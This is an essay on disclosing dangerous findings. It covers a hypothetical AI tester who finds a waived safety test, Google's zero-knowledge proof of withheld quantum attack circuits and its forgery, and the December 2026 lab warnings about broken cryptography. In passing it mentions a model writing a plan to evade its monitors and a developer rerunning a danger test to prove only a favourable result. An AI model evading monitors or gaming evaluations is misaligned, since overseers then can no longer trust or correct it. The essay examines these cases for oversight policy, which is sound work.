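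*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that the government be the first outsider told about AI abilities that could be used for both attack and defence. A finder, such as an AI company or a contracted tester, would report the ability to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", such as security agencies, other AI companies and DNA suppliers, before the public heard about them.

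The proposal includes an example similar to Dana's. During training, a company discovers that its model can break into critical infrastructure without help. It tells the coordinator, and the federal cybersecurity agency confirms the result. The company guards the model more closely, and agencies use it to find and repair weaknesses across several industries. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and can do very little with it.

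This account of what early warning could achieve is persuasive, but the company in it reports willingly. The proposal concedes that staff had no whistleblower protection, that many had signed nondisclosure agreements, that there were no deadlines for reporting, and that nobody could settle a dispute between a tester and a company over how serious a finding was. It also built on reporting rules in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. SB 53 has since given some employees in California a protected way to report, but it did not create a coordinator that could alert the makers of vulnerable software.

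### When the company is the source of the danger

Coordinated disclosure works well for the weaknesses Dana found in the water plants' control software, because they are ordinary flaws that the software's maker can repair. Dana's other finding, the waived test, is harder to handle this way because the company that would have to correct the problem is the one that waived the test.

A software maker usually learns of a flaw from the researcher who found it, but Dana's manager already knows about the waiver. Telling the company again may only give it time to look for the source of the complaint or bring the launch forward. Coordinated disclosure has a partial remedy for companies that do not respond. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to take a flaw to an outside coordinator if the maintainer has not replied within 15 days.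 An insider like Dana may need to go to the coordinator first and let it decide when to question her employer.

There may also be no repair to wait for. A company can postpone a launch, restrict who uses a model or train it to refuse certain requests, but it cannot recall model weights that other people have downloaded. Replacing a weak encryption method can take years, and security researchers already make exceptions for slow repairs. Project Zero allowed extra time for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and Anthropic agrees on separate timetables for critical infrastructure. But those exceptions lengthen the embargo, and Dana has only three weeks. Her embargo would have to end with a completed outside test or a decision to postpone the launch.

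The biggest difference is enforcement. Project Zero can publish on day 90 without anyone's permission, which is why companies take its deadline seriously. Dana has signed away that freedom, and SB 53 does not restore it. If she gave her employer a deadline, she would be either bluffing or planning to break her contract. European law is closer to Project Zero's rule because it lets an insider go public if the authorities fail to act in time.

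When a deadline passes, software researchers publish the flaw. Dana's logs are too dangerous to publish, but the news that a promised outside test has not taken place would also put pressure on the company. When a deadline for insiders passes, they should therefore release only the least dangerous fact likely to make the company act. Companies could reasonably fear that an employee with a grievance might use a deadline to expose trade secrets, but a statement this limited would contain no training methods or test scores.

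### A workable version for AI insiders

Private notice, a neutral coordinator, a deadline and a dated record would all still be useful to insiders. The coordinator could be the kind of government office that LawAI proposes, if that office had power over records and launches. Insiders would need a safe way to reach it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that ordinary encryption tools are not designed for people who may be on camera or whose computers have been tampered with, and describes visiting in person as more secure.

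The office would need enough experts to check what it received. Beri and Baker include adequate staff and funding among the features of an effective whistleblower programme. Anthropic's backlog shows that people can find problems faster than they can review them. If the office could not keep up, its deadlines would pass before anyone had checked the claims.

The launch date should set the deadline. Suppose Dana reports the waiver three weeks before the launch and includes the hash of her logs. In the first few days, the office obtains the logs, has an expert examine them and alerts the maker of the control software. The company then has a week to explain the waiver. If another team ran a stricter test, the office confirms this and closes the case without publicity. Otherwise, it postpones the launch, or announces a few days beforehand that the promised test has not taken place. A company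 that agreed to delay the launch could get more time, as Anthropic may give a maintainer 14 extra days if a repair is under way.

If the office did nothing, perhaps because the government wanted the launch, Dana should gain the right to make the same limited statement herself. Companies would object that she might still be wrong, but by then they would have had a chance to show the office why. This right would also require a change in the law, because no American statute clearly grants it.

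Confidentiality would need limits too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted reviewers, who could agree to keep reviews confidential to protect a company's reputation. Companies might then cooperate more readily. But if the office promised to keep every finding confidential, the deadline would put no pressure on the company.

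The office could publish a ledger of the reports it receives, showing a hash, a deadline and whether the case is still open. Outsiders could then see when it missed deadlines, as Garrity did with Anthropic. The office would need to add random data to each report before hashing it, because a company that suspected a complaint could otherwise guess the wording and check it against the hash. The office should also publish entries from many companies in batches, since a new entry the day after Dana's visit could identify her.

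## Google's 2026 proof that it held an attack it would not publish

An embargo works best when someone can repair the flaw before the secret gets out. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group, Google Quantum AI, announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with far less equipment than experts had thought. Repairing this flaw would take years. The group kept its method secret and published a mathematical proof that it had one.

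Bitcoin and many other systems use elliptic curve cryptography. A coin owner picks a secret number, the private key, and her computer adds a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times to produce her public key. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the private key from the public key on an ordinary computer, but a method that Peter Shor published in 1994 could do it on a large enough quantum computer. No such machine exists yet. Anyone who had one could forge the owner's signature and take her coins, and no bank could reverse the theft.

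The size of the quantum computer needed for the attack depends partly on the circuit, the sequence of operations it has to carry out. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported two circuits. One needs under 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory, each made of hundreds of physical qubits) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other needs under 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Either could run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. A fast machine that had done half the work in advance could find a private key 9 to 12 minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to steal the money before that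 happens.

### Why Google withheld the circuits

Google's group had published its earlier code-breaking circuits in full, and Craig Gidney, who found the main improvement in 2025, expected to do so again. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that he met pushback. He thinks the chance that a code-breaking quantum computer could exist within years is between 10% and 50%. If one arrives that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, may not have replaced their cryptography in time, and a published circuit might help attackers more than defenders.

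Babbush and colleagues also feared that if they said nothing, people who overestimated the equipment an attacker needs would put off the switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. But an estimate published without evidence would have been easy to dismiss, and it could have done harm even if it was wrong. Babbush and Neven (2026) argued in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that an unsupported estimate can itself be an attack on a cryptocurrency, because the currency's value depends on public confidence. Google consulted the US government and looked for a way to let sceptics check the estimate without seeing the circuits.

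### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff invented the idea in 1985. Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* (2026) explains it with the problem of colouring a map in only three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Finding such a colouring can be extremely hard.

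Suppose Ruth has found one and wants to convince Sam without showing it to him. She colours the map in private and covers every region. Sam picks a border, and Ruth uncovers the two regions on either side, which have different colours. She then covers the map again and shuffles the colours, so that all the red regions might become blue. Sam picks another border.

If Ruth is bluffing, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, Sam has at least a 1% chance of picking such a border in each round, so Ruth's chance of going undetected for 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. Sam still can't colour the map himself, because in each round he sees only two different colours chosen at random, as he could have predicted before they began.

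Google could not play this game with everyone who doubted it, so it used a proof in the form of a short file that anyone can check without interacting with Google. It made the proof with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program on secret data and proves that the public result is correct. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. If the result is 5, the proof shows that the program ran properly without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's secret data was a circuit, and its program tested the circuit and counted the qubits and gates.

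### What Google proved

Google proved that it had a circuit with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates that gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. It proved the same for a second circuit with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Each circuit performs only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve.

The full attack repeats that step 28 times. Each repetition needs another 196,608 gates to look up numbers in a table, and the full attack needs 16 more qubits. For the first circuit, the total is 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, on 1,191 qubits, which is within Google's published limits. This reasoning is standard, but Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof doesn't cover the rest of the attack or the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits. That estimate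 assumes that a huge machine can match error rates that engineers have achieved only on small ones.

The tests can also miss errors. A circuit that is wrong on a fraction *p* of all inputs passes 9,024 random tests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>9024</sup>. This assumes that the prover cannot choose the inputs. Google's program therefore calculated the inputs from the circuit itself, so that any change to the circuit would produce a new set of tests.

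A dishonest prover could exploit this by making changes that have no effect, such as flipping a qubit twice, and retrying in private until a faulty circuit passed. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest with the same kind of test, in which entrants did this openly. Of 400 scored changes to the circuit, 19 were mainly searches for a set of tests that it would pass.

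| Inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing all the tests | Average number of tries until it passes | Attacks that errors could spoil, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Less than 1 in 10<sup>39</sup> | More than 10<sup>39</sup> | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.012% | About 8,300 | 2.8% |
| 0.01% | 41% | 2 or 3 | 0.28% |

A computer could easily make 8,300 tries, so the proof can't rule out an error rate of 0.1%. Babbush and colleagues claimed only that their circuits are right on at least 99% of inputs, and retrying could not realistically fake that. The last column adds up the errors over 28 additions. Even in the worst row, most attacks would succeed, and a thief whose attack failed could run it again. So the tests were good enough for a warning, provided the program running them was sound.

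### The Trail of Bits forgery

The program was not sound. In April, about two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof, which seemed to beat Google's on every measure. It described a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's software accepted it.

The circuit really used about six million Toffoli gates. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found two kinds of mistake in Google's code. To save time, the program did not check that each instruction in the secret file was valid. Ryan wrote invalid instructions that made it carry out a Toffoli operation but skip the line that counted it. The program also let him use one qubit as both the input and the output of an operation, which erased the qubit's contents. A real quantum circuit can't erase a qubit this way, because its operations have to be reversible.

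The forgery did not show that Google's scientific claims were wrong, and Google fixed the code. But before the fix, nobody could have told a genuine proof from a forged one by checking it. Trail of Bits concludes that these proofs still require people to trust programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts.

Ryan could find the mistakes only because Google had published its testing program with good instructions. A company that kept the program secret as well would be asking the public to take its word. Babbush and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness that Google can't patch. The proof relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge it.

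### Schrottenloher's circuits

The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher, of the French institute Inria, on being the first to match Google's circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes circuits that use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher released all his code, as is usual, so that others could reproduce the results, and left discussion of Google's arguments for secrecy to others.

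Gidney was not surprised. The most resource-intensive part of adding two points is a multiplication, and Google's researchers had already described a more efficient way to multiply in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Anyone who read both papers could combine them, and Schrottenloher did. Google had checked what its proof would reveal about the circuits, but the multiplication method was already public.

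It is hard to say how much the announcement helped Schrottenloher. He knew what figures to aim for and that they were achievable. But Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, notes that he had recently co-written another paper on the same problem, with a record low number of qubits, so he might have reached those figures anyway.

The contest that Long and colleagues describe then went well past Google's result. It began in late May, and more than 100 people working with AI agents produced over 400 accepted improvements in about eight weeks. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who co-authored Google's paper, was one of the organisers. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) reports the leading entry in November.

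| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest leader (26 July) | 1,151 | 1.3 million |
| Contest leader (12 November) | 1,227 | 0.7 million |

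The contest's task is slightly easier than Google's because one of the two points is known in advance. When Long and colleagues adapted the July circuit to Google's task, it needed 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, fewer of each than either of Google's circuits.

### Gidney's case for publishing openly

Gidney enjoyed the experiment, but he concluded that "we should just publish openly". He argues that announcing a secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He says a public challenge to improve these circuits was a direct consequence of Google's paper.

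He also argues that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. As a student, the statistician George Dantzig solved two open problems because he thought they were homework. Henry Smyth had made much the same point about the atomic bomb. In April, the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson had written in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that other groups might soon find the smaller circuit once they knew it existed.

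Gidney's remaining objection is that criminals and spies can learn from a proof whom to threaten. He writes that if code-breaking quantum computers already existed, it would be idiotic to announce that you alone knew how to run their attacks with far fewer resources.

Google argued in March that computer security had long ago settled this argument by using embargoes, and that a flaw this hard to fix justified an unusually long embargo. Replacing the cryptography in a cryptocurrency is hard partly because its users have to agree on the change. Babbush and Neven urged other teams to follow Google's example. Aaronson was at first inclined to compare the decision with that of Frisch and Peierls, who did not publish their 1940 estimate of the uranium a bomb would need. But the security experts he most respects told him that their field has decades of experience with such cases and that the answer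 is to publish.

Two of Gidney's objections apply to announcing the estimate at all, with or without a proof. Full publication would also have revealed that a better circuit existed, and would have given everyone the circuit on the first day. Releasing only the proof kept the circuit secret for two months. That delay did little good, however, because nobody had a machine that could run the circuit and the switch to new cryptography will take years. Google's own target date for it is 2029. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, writes that the secrecy backfired. That seems fair if publicity about the secret helped attract the contestants.

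The proof helped persuade some people. Symbolic Software, a cryptography consultancy, cited Google's result when it advised all its clients to design new systems with post-quantum methods. The firm had reservations about relying on circuits that outsiders could not inspect, and asked for independent teams to reproduce the result. Schrottenloher's paper met that request, which Google could have met in March by publishing the circuits.

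A two-month delay would help much more with an attack that works today and that software makers can fix within months, as they did with the DNS flaw Dan Kaminsky found. But then the researcher can show the attack privately to the people who will fix it, and a public proof would only prompt others to start reconstructing it sooner. Trail of Bits adds that defenders eventually need the technical details, which a proof can't replace.

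### Which AI warnings could use such a proof

A zero-knowledge proof needs a precise statement that a program can check. Some of what Dana, the hypothetical AI tester, knows might qualify. She could in principle write a program that runs a copy of the water plants' control software, feeds it her secret attack and reports whether the attacker has gained control. The proof would show that a working attack exists. According to Babbush and colleagues, researchers had already suggested such proofs for software flaws but had mostly demonstrated them on flaws that others had reported.

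But the proof would mean nothing to readers unless they knew which software the program was testing, and that detail would help an attacker most. A private demonstration to the software's maker would be safer and more useful. The proof also wouldn't show that an AI model had found the attack, since a skilled person could have written it.

A newer kind of proof could help with that. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that a given response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the computation required at 70 to 95 times that of running the model normally. If the same factor applied to the running time of Dana's four-hour test, the proof would take 12 to 16 days, which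 only just fits into the three weeks before the launch. Dana would also need the model's weights and a great deal of her employer's computing power, so the company would have to cooperate.

These proofs seem more useful between parties who distrust each other and have no inspector they both accept. Anthropic suggests they could help check whether companies are keeping to an agreed pace of development. For example, a company might prove that a certain model scored below a danger threshold on an agreed test, without handing over the model. The checker would have to stop the company from running the test many times and proving only the result it liked, which is the trick that Long and colleagues describe. The checker could do this by choosing the questions after the company had committed to the model and allowing only one attempt.

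No program can check whether Dana's company was negligent. She might be able to prove that she holds a launch schedule with the company's digital signature and the word "waived" in it. That wouldn't show who made the decision, what they knew, or whether another team had run a stricter test. An investigator would have to read the records and question people.

A proof also could not settle whether a company is losing control of a model. It could show that the model once wrote a plan to evade its monitors. But nobody can list in advance the situations that would determine whether the model carries out that plan after release and whether anyone stops it in time, so there is no finished calculation to prove.

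## The encryption warning of December 2026 and the problem of unseen evidence

In March 2026 Google proved that it had an attack on elliptic curve cryptography without showing the attack to anyone. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but published neither the evidence nor a proof that they had it. Replacing encryption is expensive, and the US government was already telling organisations to do it sooner than planned because of findings that almost no outsiders could check.

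### From rumours to a joint statement

In late November, people on social media speculated that an AI lab had broken a widely used form of encryption. *The Guardian* reported the rumours on 28 November and noted that no company had confirmed them. In one version, a model had found a fast way to factor large numbers. That would defeat RSA, a method from the 1970s that still protects much of the web. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had seen no specific sign of an immediate practical threat.

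That weekend, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises on how to disclose a break in encryption and notify the people affected. Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, announced the group on X, then wrote that it was independent of Anthropic and that nobody should read his post as a hint. Otto found nothing on the group's website about how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority (*Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, 2026).

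On 30 November Anthropic published several papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. It had shown them to some of the group's members two weeks earlier, and to the US government. The most alarming result was a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that, against the current standards, the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations, a number with more than 300 digits, and vastly more computation than attacks already known. It recommended continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography. This was an ordinary scientific disclosure, since anyone could read the papers and disagree, but many people confused it with the secret findings that came to light two days later.

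On 2 December the US government issued two notices. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cybersecurity offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In the other, the NSA alone wrote of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" and told the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare, endorsed the government's guidance the same day. Neither notice named the companies behind the discoveries. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether the officials meant the lattice papers.

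On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which sets civilian encryption standards, announced that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to switch to them faster but did not name any weakened algorithm.

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that the government had been referring to their discoveries, as the *Financial Times* had reported two days earlier.

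| Question | What the labs disclosed | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| What did they find? | Weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography in use, unrelated to the lattice papers | Which algorithms, and how much weaker they are |
| Who found them, and how? | Researchers at each lab, separately, while testing unreleased models | The methods |
| When? | "In recent months" | The exact dates |
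| How urgent is the danger? | It is no immediate threat to the public | What an attack would cost |
| What should people do? | Follow the NSA's steps and move to the post-quantum standards, which the findings do not affect | When outsiders will be able to check the evidence |

The labs told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, had also received a briefing by 2 December. By 6 December neither lab had named an algorithm.

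### How the official advice pointed to a target

Security advice has to tell people what to stop using, which can reveal what is broken. Within hours of the notices, outsiders were reading the NSA's technical guidance for clues. Neither the labs nor any government has confirmed the outsiders' conclusions.

The most influential attempt was *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda. He began with a list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list covered elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, so it included P-256 and Curve25519, the 256-bit curves that secure most connections not yet moved to post-quantum methods. RSA was not on the list, and the NSA accepted both RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes. The NSA also allowed people to combine Curve25519 with a post-quantum method, which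 it had previously advised against, and Valsorda took this as a sign of haste. He inferred that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack did not need a quantum computer.

The computer scientist Steve Bellovin drew a similar conclusion in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He added that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggests that AI has made no progress on factoring.

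The list is weaker evidence than it looks. The consultancy Symbolic Software pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved set a decade earlier. Garrett (2026) adds in *What do we do with keys?* that the agency typically recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out is not necessarily a criticism. An official might have produced the same list for a routine reminder in a quiet year. The change of policy on combined methods is harder to explain as routine, but it shows only that the NSA was in a hurry. A 1 January deadline for national security systems, which Otto (2026) mentions in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, may be part of the reason.

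A more precise rumour was circulating by 6 December, when Cook (2026) repeated it in *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography*. Cryptographers had believed that breaking a 256-bit curve takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, but according to the rumour it takes about 2<sup>85</sup>. A million machines that each performed a trillion steps a second would then need a little over a year instead of about 11 trillion years. If the attack scales the same way for larger curves, P-384 would still take 2<sup>128</sup> steps to break, as many as people had expected for P-256. That would explain why the NSA still accepts P-384, but it is weak evidence for the rumour, because somebody could have made the rumour up to fit the NSA's advice.

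People who claimed better access also hinted at what they knew. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on 2 December that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal", as Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. The next day the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He warned that cryptographers can call something "broken" when an attack merely takes fewer steps than it should. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a blogger's timeline of the week, records that Google's Chrome team plans to stop trusting P-256 keys from the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, starting on 15 March 2027.

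These hints may add up to less than they seem to. Prince included RSA and Valsorda did not. Some of the people offering hints may also have been repeating one inference rather than confirming it independently. Schneier had quoted Valsorda's analysis in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) before he mentioned his source, and Chrome's engineers may have been reacting to the NSA's advice like everyone else.

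Even the choice of reviewers hinted at the result. Schneier noted in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026), two days before the notices, that the names on the review group's list suggested a result about public-key cryptography, the branch that includes RSA and elliptic curves. A group with a few members from every branch would have revealed less.

If Valsorda is right, the target is no longer secret, and a foreign lab with strong models knows which problem to give them. When Google withheld its circuits, outsiders still knew which problem to work on, and someone soon matched the result. An attacker would also need the attack method, though, and that may still be secret. The NSA could have revealed less by telling everyone to abandon all the older encryption methods and approving no substitutes. Many organisations can't do that quickly, and they need to know which older method is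 safest in the meantime. Helping them was probably worth giving attackers a clue.

### Mixed messages and silent experts

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the government's two notices. Valsorda suggested that they could both be true if the attack is barely practical and few organisations can afford it. Bellovin's explanation is that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, and worries about enemies who record encrypted messages now to read them decades later. Most people have no reason to protect their shopping history for that long. The original notices could have included either explanation in a sentence or two.

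Prince soon replaced his first advice with a recommendation to follow the NSA's guidelines. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, describes this as walking the advice back. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, wrote that people were reading too much into the notices and that the matter was a long-term priority rather than an emergency.

Bitcoin depends on elliptic curves, so investors had reason to worry, and the labs had not told anyone whether the mathematics behind it was affected. On 3 December it was at a two-year low, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince*. On 5 December it rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but it had lost the gain by mid-afternoon. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the government and the labs working together that day to calm people down after a week of conflicting warnings.

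The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian blamed the panic on the silence of people who could have explained the danger. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wrote that those who knew were, as he understood it, "sworn to secrecy", and that anyone who spoke out risked being cut off from the most important event in their field. NIST had said very little, and most of the useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. He feared that frightened organisations would rush to replace their encryption and take important systems offline by mistake.

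Soghoian doesn't name the people under these promises or describe the terms, and some of the silent cryptographers may have known nothing. But the pressure he describes is plausible, and it would work without any contract, because an expert who values access will be careful not to annoy whoever grants it. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret, which nobody without a clearance can answer. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics.

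Experts could have kept the method secret and still said more. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's cyber agency, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid, that it concerned algorithms other than lattice-based ones, and that it posed no immediate threat (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). He answered the question most people were asking and revealed little that the NSA's notice had not. If other experts have promised secrecy, they should at least be free to say that much, including when they disagree.

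### The credibility dilemma

The labs faced a credibility dilemma because the evidence that would make a warning believable may be what the person giving it has to withhold. An honest expert who says "I can't show you, but this is serious" sounds the same as a mistaken expert or a salesman.

Suppose 1,000 people are considering a warning, and only 100 of them have a well-founded one. People voice 80% of the well-founded warnings and 20% of the unfounded ones. The public then hears 80 well-founded warnings and 180 unfounded ones, so a warning is right about 31% of the time. Now suppose speaking has consequences that deter most people with a weak case, so that they voice only 2% of the unfounded warnings. The public still hears 80 well-founded warnings but only 18 unfounded ones, so a warning is right about 82% of the time.

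The result depends heavily on whom the cost puts off.

| Effect of the cost | Well-founded warnings voiced, out of 100 | Unfounded warnings voiced, out of 900 | Voiced warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no cost | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| It deters only people with unfounded warnings | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| It also silences half of those who would have given good warnings | 40 | 18 | 69% |
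| It cuts both kinds to a tenth | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| It deters the self-interested half of the unfounded group, but not people who are honestly mistaken | 80 | 90 | 47% |

In the fourth row, the sacrifice required to give a warning deprives the public of nine-tenths of the good warnings without making the remaining ones more credible. Heavy penalties for whistleblowers may have this effect. The last row is a problem for anyone who judges a warning by the sacrifice behind it, because someone who sincerely misread a test will give up as much as someone who read it correctly.

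A warning that is probably wrong can still justify action. If it has a 31% chance of being right, it justifies any precaution that costs less than 31% of the loss it would prevent. The December warning needed less credibility than most because organisations already have to replace these encryption methods before large quantum computers arrive. A false alarm would only have made them do it earlier and more hurriedly.

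The labs and the government said there was no immediate threat, but outsiders couldn't check that either. Officials have a reason to prevent panic, just as companies have a reason to advertise, so a reader who demands evidence for the warning should be equally wary of the reassurance.

### The suspicion of marketing

A claim that its unreleased model has found weaknesses in the internet's encryption is good publicity for a company that sells models. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a global slowdown in AI development, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public within a fortnight (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*).

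Walsh (2026) made the bluntest accusation on 1 December, a day before the government's notices, in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*. He complained that a week of ominous rumours had ended in theoretical papers about computers that do not exist. He blamed lab employees for posting vague warnings, and said security teams had wasted time investigating them. He was right that the papers threatened nobody's bank account, and Anthropic had said that its results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. His complaint about vague posts is also fair. But he was writing about the lattice papers, and his argument does not apply to the findings that officials confirmed afterwards.

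The labs replied in their joint statement that they test models' cryptographic abilities to learn what a model can do before they release it, and to give defenders time. Cryptographers come to trust a system because it survives repeated attempts to break it. The labs also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good defence of doing the research, but a weaker answer to the suspicion that the labs enjoy talking about it. It is also in some tension with what OpenAI had told its own staff. *The Information* reported on 30 November that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had asked researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

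The sequence of events makes a publicity stunt less likely. The labs went to the government first, and the first notices did not credit them by name. They confirmed their role only after a newspaper had reported it. They also promised new safeguards to keep their models from helping with attacks on widely used cryptography, which makes the product slightly less useful to some paying customers. A British official with no financial stake in the labs called the discovery valid. The labs may still welcome the publicity, and they could profit from a warning that is true.

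Both labs also had a record that outsiders could check. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic published in July, one on a signature scheme called HAWK and an improved one on a reduced version of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about how hard certain problems are, and the review group notes that this had already led to slightly faster attacks on some lattices. A 10% starting figure is too low for organisations with results like these. If half of a lab's potential warnings are well founded, 80% of those it voices will be right, even if it loses nothing by speaking. The weaknesses are therefore very probably real, but their severity is much less certain because nobody has offered evidence of it.

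### What can stand in for the evidence

Personal sacrifice played almost no part in December. No named employee is known to have given anything up, and the companies risked mainly their reputations. An individual can use this remedy, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he put his equity at stake, but it is crude, for the reasons in the table. A signed declaration to investigators, with criminal penalties for lying, is a better filter because it creates a serious risk for liars and very little for honest people, though it doesn't catch honest mistakes.

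A company can also act on its own warning. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their plans to replace their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. This is better evidence than a warning alone because the work takes up engineers' time. But it is still only a promise, and the labs would have had to make the switch eventually, so if the alarm proved false, they would only have hurried unnecessarily. Outsiders will be able to check part of the change, since anyone who connects to a company's website can see which encryption it uses. An employee cannot order such a change, but she can tell an investigator about protective steps her employer has already taken and ask why it took them.

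If two labs independently found the same danger, that would be strong evidence that it is real. Suppose two people separately assess each possible danger in the earlier calculation. Both would warn the public in 64 well-founded cases and 36 unfounded ones, so a double warning would be right 64% of the time, compared with 31% for a single one. The labs say they worked separately, but not that they found the same weakness, and withholding their timelines makes it harder to judge whether either had heard about the other's result. Insiders can rarely get independent confirmation without an office that collects reports from several companies.

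Vetted reviewers did the most to make the December warning credible, though haphazardly. Whitehouse's confirmation helped, but his agency got its information from the NSA, and he did not say whether British experts had tested the findings themselves. The new review group, CIRG, would have been a natural choice to assess them. Its members come from several countries, serve in a personal capacity, and had just shown with the lattice papers that they would contradict frightening headlines. But CIRG has published no assessment of the secret findings. If its members have seen them, the group should say so and give a verdict. If not, the labs should explain why they consulted the group only about the less urgent result.

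This remedy is probably also the best one for an individual, as Dan Kaminsky's private briefings suggest. Dana, the hypothetical AI tester, could ask the California Attorney General to have an expert examine her logs.

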